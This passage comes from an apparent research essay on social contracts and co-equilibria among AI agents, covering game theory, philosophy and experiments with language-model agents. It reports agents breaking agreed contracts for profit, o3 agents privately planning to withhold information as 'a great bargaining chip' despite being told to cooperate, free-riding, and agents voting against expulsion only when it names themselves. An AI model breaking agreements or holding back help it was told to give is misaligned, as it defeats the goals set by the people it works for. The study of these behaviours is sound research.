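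An agent may still refuse to sign if it expects others to cooperate anyway. Willis and colleagues give the example of the game Chicken, in which a player gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 if both cooperate. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate has no reason to pay for that cooperation.

### Contracts between language models

Recent experiments let language models write and accept their own contracts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the cap game. They told each model to maximize its own points. Every player proposed a contract with payments for particular actions, and the players voted for every proposal they approved of. The winning contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

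The results below use a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Population | No contracts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| all six models equally common | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| after 1,000 rounds in which better-scoring models became more common | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Pressure to score well made outcomes slightly worse without contracts but much better with them. The models often drafted good contracts in the simpler games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In a game of trust between an investor and a partner who may keep the returns, most models' proposals did this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

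This voting procedure allows bad equilibria, unlike the single-proposer procedure in the theorem. If Bill expects Rose to reject every contract and defect, he gains nothing by accepting one. The models still accepted most of the winning contracts, so this problem had little effect in practice.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer task. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left. The players can promise to pay for each other's steps as they go, but nothing enforces these promises.

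Before setting out, they could also negotiate a binding contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, software turned the agreement into code and moved the chips automatically. In another, the agreement remained an ordinary conversation, and a separate language model read it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next step. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the two forms had opposite effects:

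| Type of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| none | 61% |
| contract in code | 79% |
| contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Contracts in ordinary language and contracts in code both covered an average of 2.6 squares per game. Players needed four, so they still had to trade for the rest. Those with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer than half as many further trades as those with a contract in code. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the agents treat it as complete.

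Across all boards, contracts written in code raised the average joint reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. Most models played each board only once with each type of contract, and always against a copy of themselves, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Who enforces the transfers?

All of these schemes assume that the transfers take place. Willis and colleagues mention three ways to ensure this: courts, smart contracts, and agents that play through programs that can inspect one another beforehand. In the board game, software enforces the contract, and a player that can't make a promised payment scores 0. Each solution has to be in place before the agents rely on it, and the agents have to trust the solution itself.

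*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts without enforcement. Two language-model agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks, with random prices, spoilage and delivery losses. Depending on the model and setting, agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. They still broke contracts when keeping them became easier, so bad luck can't explain every breach.

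Direct instructions to comply, or institutional incentives against breaking contracts, cut the rate at which agents broke them to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The agents also earned much less, because breaking contracts had been profitable. Even modest enforcement may prevent many breaches, but these agents did not treat an agreement as binding just because they had made it.

Uncertainty also made the contracts worse. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule for making gradual concessions did better than the models. Unless prompted, the agents rarely wrote clauses covering supply shortages.

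### What can the enforcer observe?

An enforcer has to know whether the conditions for a payment have been met. If a caterer delivers too few meals, the customer may not be able to tell whether the caterer sold some elsewhere or lost them to spoilage. A fine for every shortfall would compensate the customer in both cases, but it would also make the caterer pay for bad luck, so a cautious caterer might not sign. Fining only deliberate breaches would require evidence of what caused the shortfall.

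Sharing rewards is one way to reduce this problem. Under the scheme of Willis and colleagues, each agent hands over a share of its earnings whether or not it cooperated, so nobody has to establish who defected. But the enforcer needs to see those earnings, and an agent that can hide some of them has a new way to cheat.

### Who gets the gain?

A contract can leave nobody worse off and still give nearly all the benefit to one side, as Bill's proposal does. Language models produced some very unequal contracts too. Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in which players promised each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39 per cent of these contracts gave points to one side only, and for two of the models the figure was 74 per cent.

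On the same kind of board, contracts about squares instead raised the earnings of the player that needed help by 68 per cent, while the stronger player earned about the same as without a contract. In theory the stronger player could have demanded most of the gain. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find such deals because they would have had to work out a new route and a new contract together. If so, more capable negotiators may divide the gain less evenly.

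Designers can influence the division through the rules of negotiation. Voting on everyone's proposals, as in *CoopEval*, removes the advantage of being the only proposer, but the results were still uneven. With all six models equally common, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 on the scale where full cooperation scores 1, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that the agents bargain over the surplus, with the original game as the fallback if they fail to agree. This protects what each agent would get without a deal, but it also favours agents that would do well without one.

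Willis and colleagues propose adding a neutral party called the lawyer. In one of their examples, two players earn 9 and 3 when both cooperate. The transfers needed to secure cooperation leave them with 6 and 2, and 4 points remain to be assigned. The stronger player can't keep these points, because it would have a reason to defect. The lawyer can divide them by an agreed standard of fairness, for instance 2 points each, which brings the payoffs to 8 and 4. Since the lawyer pays only players that cooperated, the stronger player recovers part of what it gave up and still has no reason to defect.

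## Why would an agent keep a contract it could break at no cost?

Payments can make agents keep a contract that they would otherwise gain by breaking. A co-equilibrium raises a different problem because it protects each agent's own goal even if all the others deviate, but achieves the societal goal only if everyone complies. An agent whose own goal is safe whether or not it complies loses nothing by breaking the contract, but a single breach may defeat the societal goal.

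Suppose three robots, Red, Blue and Green, each deliver parcels along a private corridor. At the end of the day, each robot either parks in its bay or stops in the shared aisle, which is the building's fire exit. The societal goal is to keep the aisle clear overnight.

| Robots that stop in the aisle | Parcels delivered | Aisle clear |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | yes |
| one, two or three | all | no |

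The plan "deliver, then park in the bay" is a co-equilibrium, because no robot can stop another's deliveries and the aisle stays clear if all three follow the plan. But if the robots care only about their deliveries, all eight combinations of parking choices are Nash equilibria, and seven of them block the aisle.

Enqvist and Goranko call the co-equilibrium strongly stable because no agent is interested in leaving it. But Green has no reason to follow it either. If stopping in the aisle saved even a little battery power, that would be enough to make Green leave it.

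### Own goal first, societal goal second

Enqvist and Goranko's assumption that agents are individually rational first and collectively rational second contains an answer. We can write it as a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst:

| Rank | Own goal | Societal goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met |
| 2 | met | missed |
| 3 | missed | met |
| 4 | missed | missed |

Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

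When everyone follows a co-equilibrium, every agent gets its best outcome, so no agent or group of agents can gain by deviating. An agent that keeps to the plan can't fall below rank 2, whatever the others do, because the plan guarantees its own goal. In the parking example, Green now drops from rank 1 to rank 2 if it stops in the aisle while the other two robots park.

The ranking doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. If Red and Blue both stop in the aisle, neither can clear it by moving alone, so neither gains by parking. Five of the eight combinations are still Nash equilibria: the one where all three robots park and the four where at least two stop in the aisle. However, parking is never worse for Green than stopping in the aisle, and it is better if the other two park. So Green has a reason to park as long as it sees some chance that they will.

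Making the societal goal easier to achieve can weaken this reason. Suppose the aisle is wide enough for people to get past one robot, but not two. Green's choice now matters only if exactly one of the others stops in the aisle. If Green is sure that both will park elsewhere, it loses nothing by stopping in the aisle, and if all three robots think this way, they block the exit.

The ranking also means that an agent will abandon the shared goal over the smallest conflict with its own. If stopping in the aisle improved Green's chance of making its next delivery by one in a million, Green would stop there, however much this harmed the others.

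### What is known about ranked preferences

*Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2017) studies agents with a similar ranking. Each agent wants first to visit certain states again and again, and second to keep its long-run average cost low. For example, a factory robot must deliver packages and would prefer to use little fuel. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) also puts each agent's goal first and its costs second.

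The 2017 paper looks for *strict* Nash equilibria, in which an agent that deviates ends up worse off. An ordinary Nash equilibrium also allows deviations that leave the agent just as well off, as the parking plan does when robots care only about deliveries.

Finding a strict equilibrium is similar to finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but the path must give every agent more than it could get by leaving the path and being punished by all the others. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that deciding whether a strict equilibrium with finite memory exists is in NP, so a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

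*Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2021) allows the first goal to be any formula of a standard temporal logic. The problem is then far harder in the worst case, because it becomes complete for doubly exponential time.

In the main example, two warehouse robots have to pass through the same junction to reach the exit. Each robot's first goal is to visit the exit between loads and never crash. Its second goal is to load as often as possible. In one equilibrium, the robots take turns at the junction and each picks up a load every six steps.

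A designer can also ask whether some equilibrium has a further property, such as both robots loading forever. But this property is not part of any agent's preferences, so it gives the agents no reason to choose that equilibrium over another. The societal goal gives them a reason only if it is in their own rankings.

The societal goal's place in each robot's ranking also matters. Suppose parking in the bay every night uses slightly more power than stopping in the aisle. Robots that rank deliveries first and saving power second will all stop in the aisle. If they rank the societal goal second and saving power third, the plan in which all three park in the bay is an equilibrium, because each robot would rather use the extra power than block the exit. A robot that expects another to block the exit anyway will still stop in the aisle to save power.

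The model of Bouyer and colleagues (2012) fits the social contract more closely. Each agent has several goals, each either met or missed, and ranks the possible combinations of met goals, for example lexicographically. Every agent can then rank the societal goal second. When all the goals are to visit certain states infinitely often, deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is also in NP.

Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, look for equilibria among agents with longer lists of priorities, such as drivers at a busy intersection. Each agent pursues a lower priority only as far as this doesn't compromise a higher one.

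### How much must agents care about the total?

When goals can be met to different degrees, two options rarely satisfy an agent's first goal equally, so its second goal rarely affects its choice. In the cap game, if Bill puts his own payoff first, he will keep his cap however much he would like the exchange to succeed. To cooperate, he has to be willing to give up some of his own payoff to raise the total.

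Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much weight the total needs. They add a multiple α of social welfare to each agent's payoff:

> *r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + α · (the sum of all agents' payoffs)

The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. In the cap game, the exchange has the highest total, 4. With the added term, it is worth 2 + 4α to Bill. If he keeps his cap while Rose hands over hers, the total is 3 and the outcome is worth 3 + 3α to him. He has no reason to defect if

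> 2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α, which means α ≥ 1.

The selfishness level is therefore 1. With α = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 6, 6 | 3, 6 |
| **Bill defects** | 6, 3 | 3, 3 |

Bill is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever Rose does, so mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If α is any higher, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

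We can find the same number by dividing the deviator's gain by the resulting drop in the group's total. Bill gains 1 by defecting from the exchange and reduces the total by 1, so the ratio is 1. If a game has a single best outcome, its selfishness level is the highest such ratio among the deviations that would benefit an agent.

With α = 1, Bill values a point for Rose half as much as a point for himself. The proportions are the same when each player keeps two thirds of its earnings and pays the rest to the other, which was the break-even point in the scheme of Willis and colleagues. In larger groups, however, caring about others can achieve more than paying them. Suppose each agent can give up 1 to create 2, shared equally among the others. An agent that refuses gains 1 and lowers the group's total by 1, so the selfishness level is 1 for any number of agents. With payments, 100 agents could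 keep only about 2 per cent of their earnings, because each payment has to be divided among the others, whereas all 100 can care about the same point.

If each agent's help is worth 2 to *every* other agent, the selfishness level falls as the group grows, to 1/17 for ten agents. It rises with the size of the group in a *public goods game*, where players pay into a pot that is multiplied by *c* and shared equally among all *n* of them. A player who holds back 1 gains 1 − *c*/*n* and costs the group *c* − 1, so for *n* ≥ *c* the level is

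> (1 − *c*/*n*) / (*c* − 1).

If the pot doubles, the level is 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for a hundred. If it triples, the level for a hundred players falls to 0.485. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed both effects in people, who are more tempted to hold back in larger groups and less tempted when the pot is multiplied by more.

In some games, no finite weight on the shared goal is enough. Suppose two users draw amounts *x* and *y* from a shared resource, and each unit drawn is worth 1 − *x* − *y*. The total value is highest when they draw 0.5 between them, for example 0.25 each. A user who then takes 0.01 more gains 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001, so the ratio of gain to loss is 24. If the user takes only 0.001 more, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the overuse shrinks. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for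 this kind of problem, known as the tragedy of the commons.

The parking example is at the other extreme. If a robot gets 1 for its deliveries and α for a clear aisle, any α above zero gives it a reason to park when the others do, because parking doesn't reduce its payoff from deliveries. A lexicographic ranking works like a weight that is too small to outweigh the agent's own goal but large enough to settle ties.

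### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a Foole who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that people who unite for protection won't knowingly accept someone who breaks agreements. The Foole can belong to their society only if they misjudge him, which he can't count on, and he can't survive for long outside it.

This reply gives an agent in a co-equilibrium little reason to keep its contract. Hobbes's threat of exclusion works because people need each other's protection. An agent with a safe strategy can achieve its own goal without help, so the others can't endanger that goal by shutting it out. Exclusion can deter it only if it wants something more from them. But such an agent also has less reason than the Foole to break its agreements. The Foole breaks them for gain, but Green gains nothing by blocking the aisle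 unless this saves it power or effort.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier asked what reason a person can have for accepting a constraint "independent of his desires and interests" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contrasts two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what serves it best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep them too, even when it could gain by cheating.

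MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because this brings the highest payoff an agent can realistically get from dealing with others like itself, and that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

For the disposition to pay, agents must be able to detect it. Suppose players meet in random pairs to play the cap game, and half of them are constrained maximisers. These recognise each other nine times in ten and exchange caps, and otherwise keep their caps. Sometimes they also mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own and hand over a cap for nothing. The average payoffs depend on how often this happens:

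| Chance of trusting a straightforward maximiser | Constrained players get | Straightforward players get |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 2.00 |

In general, let *r* be the proportion of constrained players, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser. Constrained players do better if

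> *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

Agents disposed to keep contracts must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to trust a cheat when they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as likely when they make up a tenth. The disposition is therefore harder to sustain the rarer it is.

Even if an agent benefits from having the disposition, acting on it may be irrational. Once Rose has committed herself to handing over her cap, Bill still does better by keeping his own. Critics of Gauthier argue that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to do something irrational. For example, a country may deter attacks by being disposed to retaliate even when doing so would be ruinous for it, but if another country attacks anyway, retaliating only adds to the damage.

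A co-equilibrium avoids both objections. A constrained maximiser has to know whom it is dealing with, because it loses if it cooperates with a cheat. An agent in a co-equilibrium doesn't need this information, since its own goal is safe even if everyone else cheats. It also doesn't have to act against its preferences to comply. For example, a collectively minded robot never does worse, by its own ranking, if it parks.

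In return, it has to give up many profitable agreements. Constrained maximisers can exchange caps if they recognise each other, but agents that put their own payoffs first can't in a single round without payments or a change in the rules.

### Binmore's self-enforcing contract

Ken Binmore, an economist, holds that a social contract must be an equilibrium because nothing outside a society can enforce it. Police officers and judges are players too, and they will enforce the rules only if they have their own reasons to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory as combining two games. In the *game of life*, biological evolution sets the conditions under which people bargain. In the *game of morals*, they bargain over the terms of their society. Binmore argues that the outcome closely resembles John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles without knowing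 their own place in society.

A co-equilibrium is an equilibrium for robots that care only about deliveries, but so is blocking the fire exit. The robots' concern for the societal goal must therefore be why they choose the co-equilibrium, and Binmore's approach requires an explanation of why that concern would last. Suppose a firm replaces its robots each year with copies of those that delivered the most parcels. Robots that block the exit deliver as many parcels as those that park, so this selection would not preserve a concern for keeping the exit clear.

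A few indifferent agents may also affect how the others behave. The encyclopedia cites Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's argument that in political institutions "bad behavior drives out good", because even a few self-seekers can lead everyone else to become self-interested. Something similar happens in the parking example, without any change in the robots' preferences. If Red and Blue are certain that Green will block the aisle, parking achieves nothing, and they will stop parking if it uses extra power.

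### Team reasoning

The lexicographic ranking leaves agents with a coordination problem, since "everyone parks" is only one of several equilibria. Gold and Colman (2018) argue that standard game theory can't explain why players choose the outcome that is best for all of them, even when their interests coincide, but that *team reasoning* can.

In the earlier corridor example, two robots block each other unless both keep left, earning 5 each, or both keep right, earning 4 each. A robot that asks "what should I do?" should keep left only if it expects the other to do so. The other robot faces the same question, so neither can settle it by working out what the other will do. A team reasoner instead asks "what should *we* do?" It concludes that both should keep left, so it keeps left.

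Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, distinguish this from altruism. An altruist cares about other people but still acts as an individual on her own preferences. Altruism wouldn't solve the corridor problem. If each robot gave extra weight to the total, it would find two outcomes more attractive, the one where both keep left and the one where both keep right, and each would still be an equilibrium.

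Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the fullest theories of team reasoning, and they disagree about what to do when some people may not think of themselves as team members. In Bacharach's theory, the team's plan can allow for the chance that some won't take part. In Sugden's, members act on the plan only if they have reason to expect that the others will too.

In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden finds strong similarities between constrained maximisation and earlier work on coordination by Thomas Schelling and David Hodgson. Gauthier had argued in 1975 that players can coordinate without departing from conventional principles of individually rational choice.

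Of these accounts, team reasoning is closest to Enqvist and Goranko's social contract, because Enqvist and Goranko assign the societal goal to the group of all agents. The main difference is that a team reasoner may take risks for the team. In the cap game, the exchange is best for the two players together, so a team reasoner may hand over a cap and end up with nothing if the other player doesn't reason the same way.

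Enqvist and Goranko's agents don't take such risks. We can think of them as using both kinds of reasoning in turn. Each agent first works out, as an individual, which strategies protect its own goal, then chooses among them as a member of the group. Green's deliveries are safe wherever it spends the night, so it can consider what the three robots should do together, which is to park in their bays.

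## What have experiments with AI agents found?

A collectively minded agent secures its own goal first and then helps with the shared one. Few researchers who built groups of artificial agents had this definition in mind, but their experiments help answer whether agents serve a shared goal when doing so doesn't hurt their own, whether they still serve it when it does, and whether they protect themselves when others deviate.

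### Two simulations of social contracts

The 2019 film *The Platform* is set in a tower with prisoners on every floor. A platform of food descends from the top, and the prisoners above can eat everything before it reaches those below. Scott, Dubied and Pitt, in *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games*, turned this into a simulation in 2022, with 100 programmed agents, one to a floor. Each run lasted 60 days. After 30 days the agents moved to random floors, and new agents replaced any that died. There were four types:

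| Type | What it eats |
|---|---|
| altruist | nothing |
| collectivist | only what it needs to survive, and only when close to death |
| selfish | enough to stay healthy |
| narcissist | as much as it can |

Almost no agents died in a tower of collectivists. In a tower of altruists, the agents starved, and so did the altruists that replaced them. They gave up their lives for the group but saved nobody, because no one was left to eat the food.

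Neighbours could also offer each other treaties, such as a promise to take at most 5 units of food for 5 days while in good health. An agent signed only if it expected to do better with the treaty than without. Enqvist and Goranko's condition also concerns the agent's own goal, but it is stronger because it requires a guarantee. When the agents' types were fixed, treaties made little difference, because agents accepted only those that let them eat what they would have eaten anyway.

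Treaties mattered more when hunger and a low floor could make agents more selfish. One treaty led to worse results than no communication. It stopped applying to agents in poor health, which then ate far more than the 2 units that could help them. A treaty that limited weak agents to 2 units worked much better. Agents that had signed it as collectivists still obeyed it after becoming selfish or even narcissistic.

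The agents all kept their treaties because Scott and colleagues programmed them to. The simulation therefore compares the effects of different treaties, but can't show whether agents would keep them by choice. An agent on a low floor in the simulation also has no safe strategy, since the agents above can always empty the platform.

*Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024) puts agents on a shared "megabike". The riders look for boxes of energy and try to escape a threat that can destroy the bike. They have to agree on who steers, which box to aim for and how to share the energy in it. No rider can see how hard the others pedal, so each has a reason to save its own energy. Riders can expel a member that breaks the rules.

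A social contract here is a list of numerical rules that replaces constant discussion. For example, the riders might consider only boxes that are within 100 units and whose energy is at least 1.5 times their distance. They negotiate the rules once and then apply them for up to 100 rounds.

In the main experiment, a rule limited 100 agents to boxes within 1,000 units. In some runs, the agents could change this limit by 5 per cent at a time. Those low on energy proposed a looser limit, and the others proposed a tighter one. With 2.5 boxes per agent, the agents survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the rule and about 40 if they couldn't. With no boxes, they survived for about 20 rounds either way.

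This is evidence that a contract should be easy to revise when conditions change. But the paper left the comparison in its title, between contracts and deliberation, for future work. The published results don't include how many riders shirked or which ones the others expelled, so they don't show whether any agent was made worse off so that the group could survive.

### Early societies of language models

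Unlike programmed agents, which do what their designers decided in advance, language models choose their actions in response to written instructions, so their behaviour can surprise the experimenter.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what the others took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely. The instructions were worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

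GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but its groups kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. The figure was 47 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. With most of the models, the resource never lasted the full 12 months in any run.

Many of these failures look like poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, groups survived 4 months longer on average. Talking helped too, as groups of the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent without it.

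GovSim has no co-equilibrium if each agent's goal is to have fish every month. Any agent can try to take all the fish in the lake, so no agent can guarantee its own supply. When a group succeeds, it is because its members trust each other, or at least act as if they do.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, tested Hobbes's version of the social contract on nine GPT-3.5 agents. They told the agents to put their own survival and interests first. Each agent needed one unit of food a day and could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. A victim of robbery could fight back or submit. Submission was a permanent contract in which the robber became the victim's superior and was expected to protect it. Over time, all the agents usually came under a single ruler. The table shows average behaviour over 85 runs:

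| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| robbery | 39% | 4% |
| robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| farming | 48% | 74% |
| offers to trade | 13% | 23% |

The simulation's rules partly explain this peace, since a subordinate could not resist its superior or end the contract. Such a contract is also nearly the opposite of a co-equilibrium, because an agent that signs it gives up its means of self-defence and depends on its ruler. No agent gave anything away in any of the runs.

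### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) came closest to testing whether agents are collectively minded. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds. Each always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. An agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, but all the agents were instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

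An ideal group completed about 204 tasks. To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange in turn. If software makes all the requests, the remaining losses come mainly from agents that fail to send information. If software answers all the requests, the losses come from agents that fail to ask for what they need or to submit finished work. These are the results for eight models from 2025, as a share of the ideal group's output:

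| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shared almost everything. OpenAI's o3 could do the work, as the last column shows, but it held information back. In 39 per cent of the private notes they wrote before acting, o3 agents planned to withhold information or bargain with it. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

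The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests truthfully without automation, but its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how it behaved.

A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of what a task earned, almost tripled o3's output. We would expect this from an agent that is indifferent to helping, since a small reward is enough to persuade it to help. But an explicit instruction to send information when asked also raised o3's output by 83 per cent, without any reward. Part of the problem was apparently that o3 didn't take "cooperate" to mean "send what others ask for".

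Agents in this game lose nothing directly by helping, but they do give up leverage, because each agent also needs information from the others. By contrast, a robot that has made its deliveries and only has to park has nothing left to bargain for. The experiment therefore shows that some models withhold such help while they still depend on others, but not what they would do once their own goals were secure.

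### When helping has a cost

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied their contributions by 1.6. If all seven shared one pot, each token contributed produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.23 to its contributor.

Before paying, each agent chose between two groups with separate pots. In one of them, members received 20 extra tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. The instructions didn't tell the agents what to aim for. The table counts an agent as a free rider in any round in which it paid in 5 tokens or fewer:

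| Model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, although o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They encouraged cooperation mainly through punishment, whereas all the models gave more rewards than punishments.

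More recent models also put themselves first when told to. Without contracts, all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 defected in one-off dilemmas. Playing repeatedly with the same partner led to some cooperation, but there was much less when partners changed.

These results are consistent with Enqvist and Goranko's assumption, because a collectively minded agent that wants as many tokens as possible would also keep them. The models that contributed generously depart from the assumption, because they gave up some of their own payoff for the group.

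The greatest sacrifice an agent can make for its group is to give up its own place in it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write their own laws, including laws that expel members. Five copies of a model fished for 12 rounds. Each needed 7 units a round and starved if it fell short and had no savings. The agents wrote laws as short programs, and software carried out those that passed by majority vote.

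Rehm tested eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each in three versions of the lake. In the second and third versions, the lake shrank during the first few rounds. The group needed 35 units a round in total:

| Lake | Lasting catch per round | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
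| tight | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| scarce | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The last two columns give the share of runs that reached the end without starvation, not counting expelled agents as starving. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the difference could be due to chance once we allow for Rehm's six comparisons of this kind. Laws made almost no difference when the lake could not feed everyone.

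The scarce lake could feed only four agents in the long run. The agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. In that lake, they voted on 118 bills that named members to expel. Of these, 91 named two or more, and only one of the 91 passed. It named four agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. This happened in the only run with the scarce lake and ordinary voting in which nobody starved, and it left a single agent fishing.

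Two changes each raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Letting the models reason at length helped them agree on which agents to give up, and they reduced their numbers in all eleven successful runs. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start changed the game so that every agent's goal could be met, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs.

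Reasoning increased cooperation in Rehm's fishery, but reasoning models contributed less in the public goods game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably lead to cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when coordinating requires no sacrifice.

### When others deviate

Piatti and colleagues tested how a selfish newcomer affects a cooperative group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 35 units. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but when persuasion failed, they had no way to protect their own supply.

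*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies a harsher threat. The rules of its simulation, SovSim, allow one agent to seize everything left in the shared pool, so all the others depend on its restraint.

The public goods game offers a safe action. An agent that joins the group without punishments and keeps its tokens is guaranteed 20. If it puts all its tokens into a pot shared by seven and nobody else contributes, it gets back less than 5. Free-riding is therefore both the cautious choice and the greedy one, so we can't tell from the contributions alone which motive an agent had. o1-mini's explanations suggest greed, since it wrote about maximising its own payoff.

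Rehm's votes give the clearest evidence that agents protect themselves. Agents sometimes wrote a general rule for expelling members and learned whom it would expel only when they saw a preview. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3 per cent of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models supported their own bills less often when the preview named their own agent.

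But one sentence in the prompt could reverse this. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on one fixed expulsion law. With the scarce lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. Adding a mention of a duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Apparently, a designer or anyone else who can add a sentence to the prompt can decide whether an agent puts its own goal first.

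The agents were also poor at guarding against future threats. Rehm took a law from one of the runs that would expel an agent, and changed only when the expulsion would happen. When it would happen at once, so that the ballot named the victim, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when it would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had understood the law. Yet they were as willing to approve it when they would be the victim as when another agent would.

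This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to judge a social contract, because an agent that reacts only to threats aimed specifically at it will sign unsafe contracts.

### Testing the contract itself

None of these experiments tests whether agents accept a plan because it protects their own goals, and then keep it although they could break it. Each of them lacks at least one necessary part:

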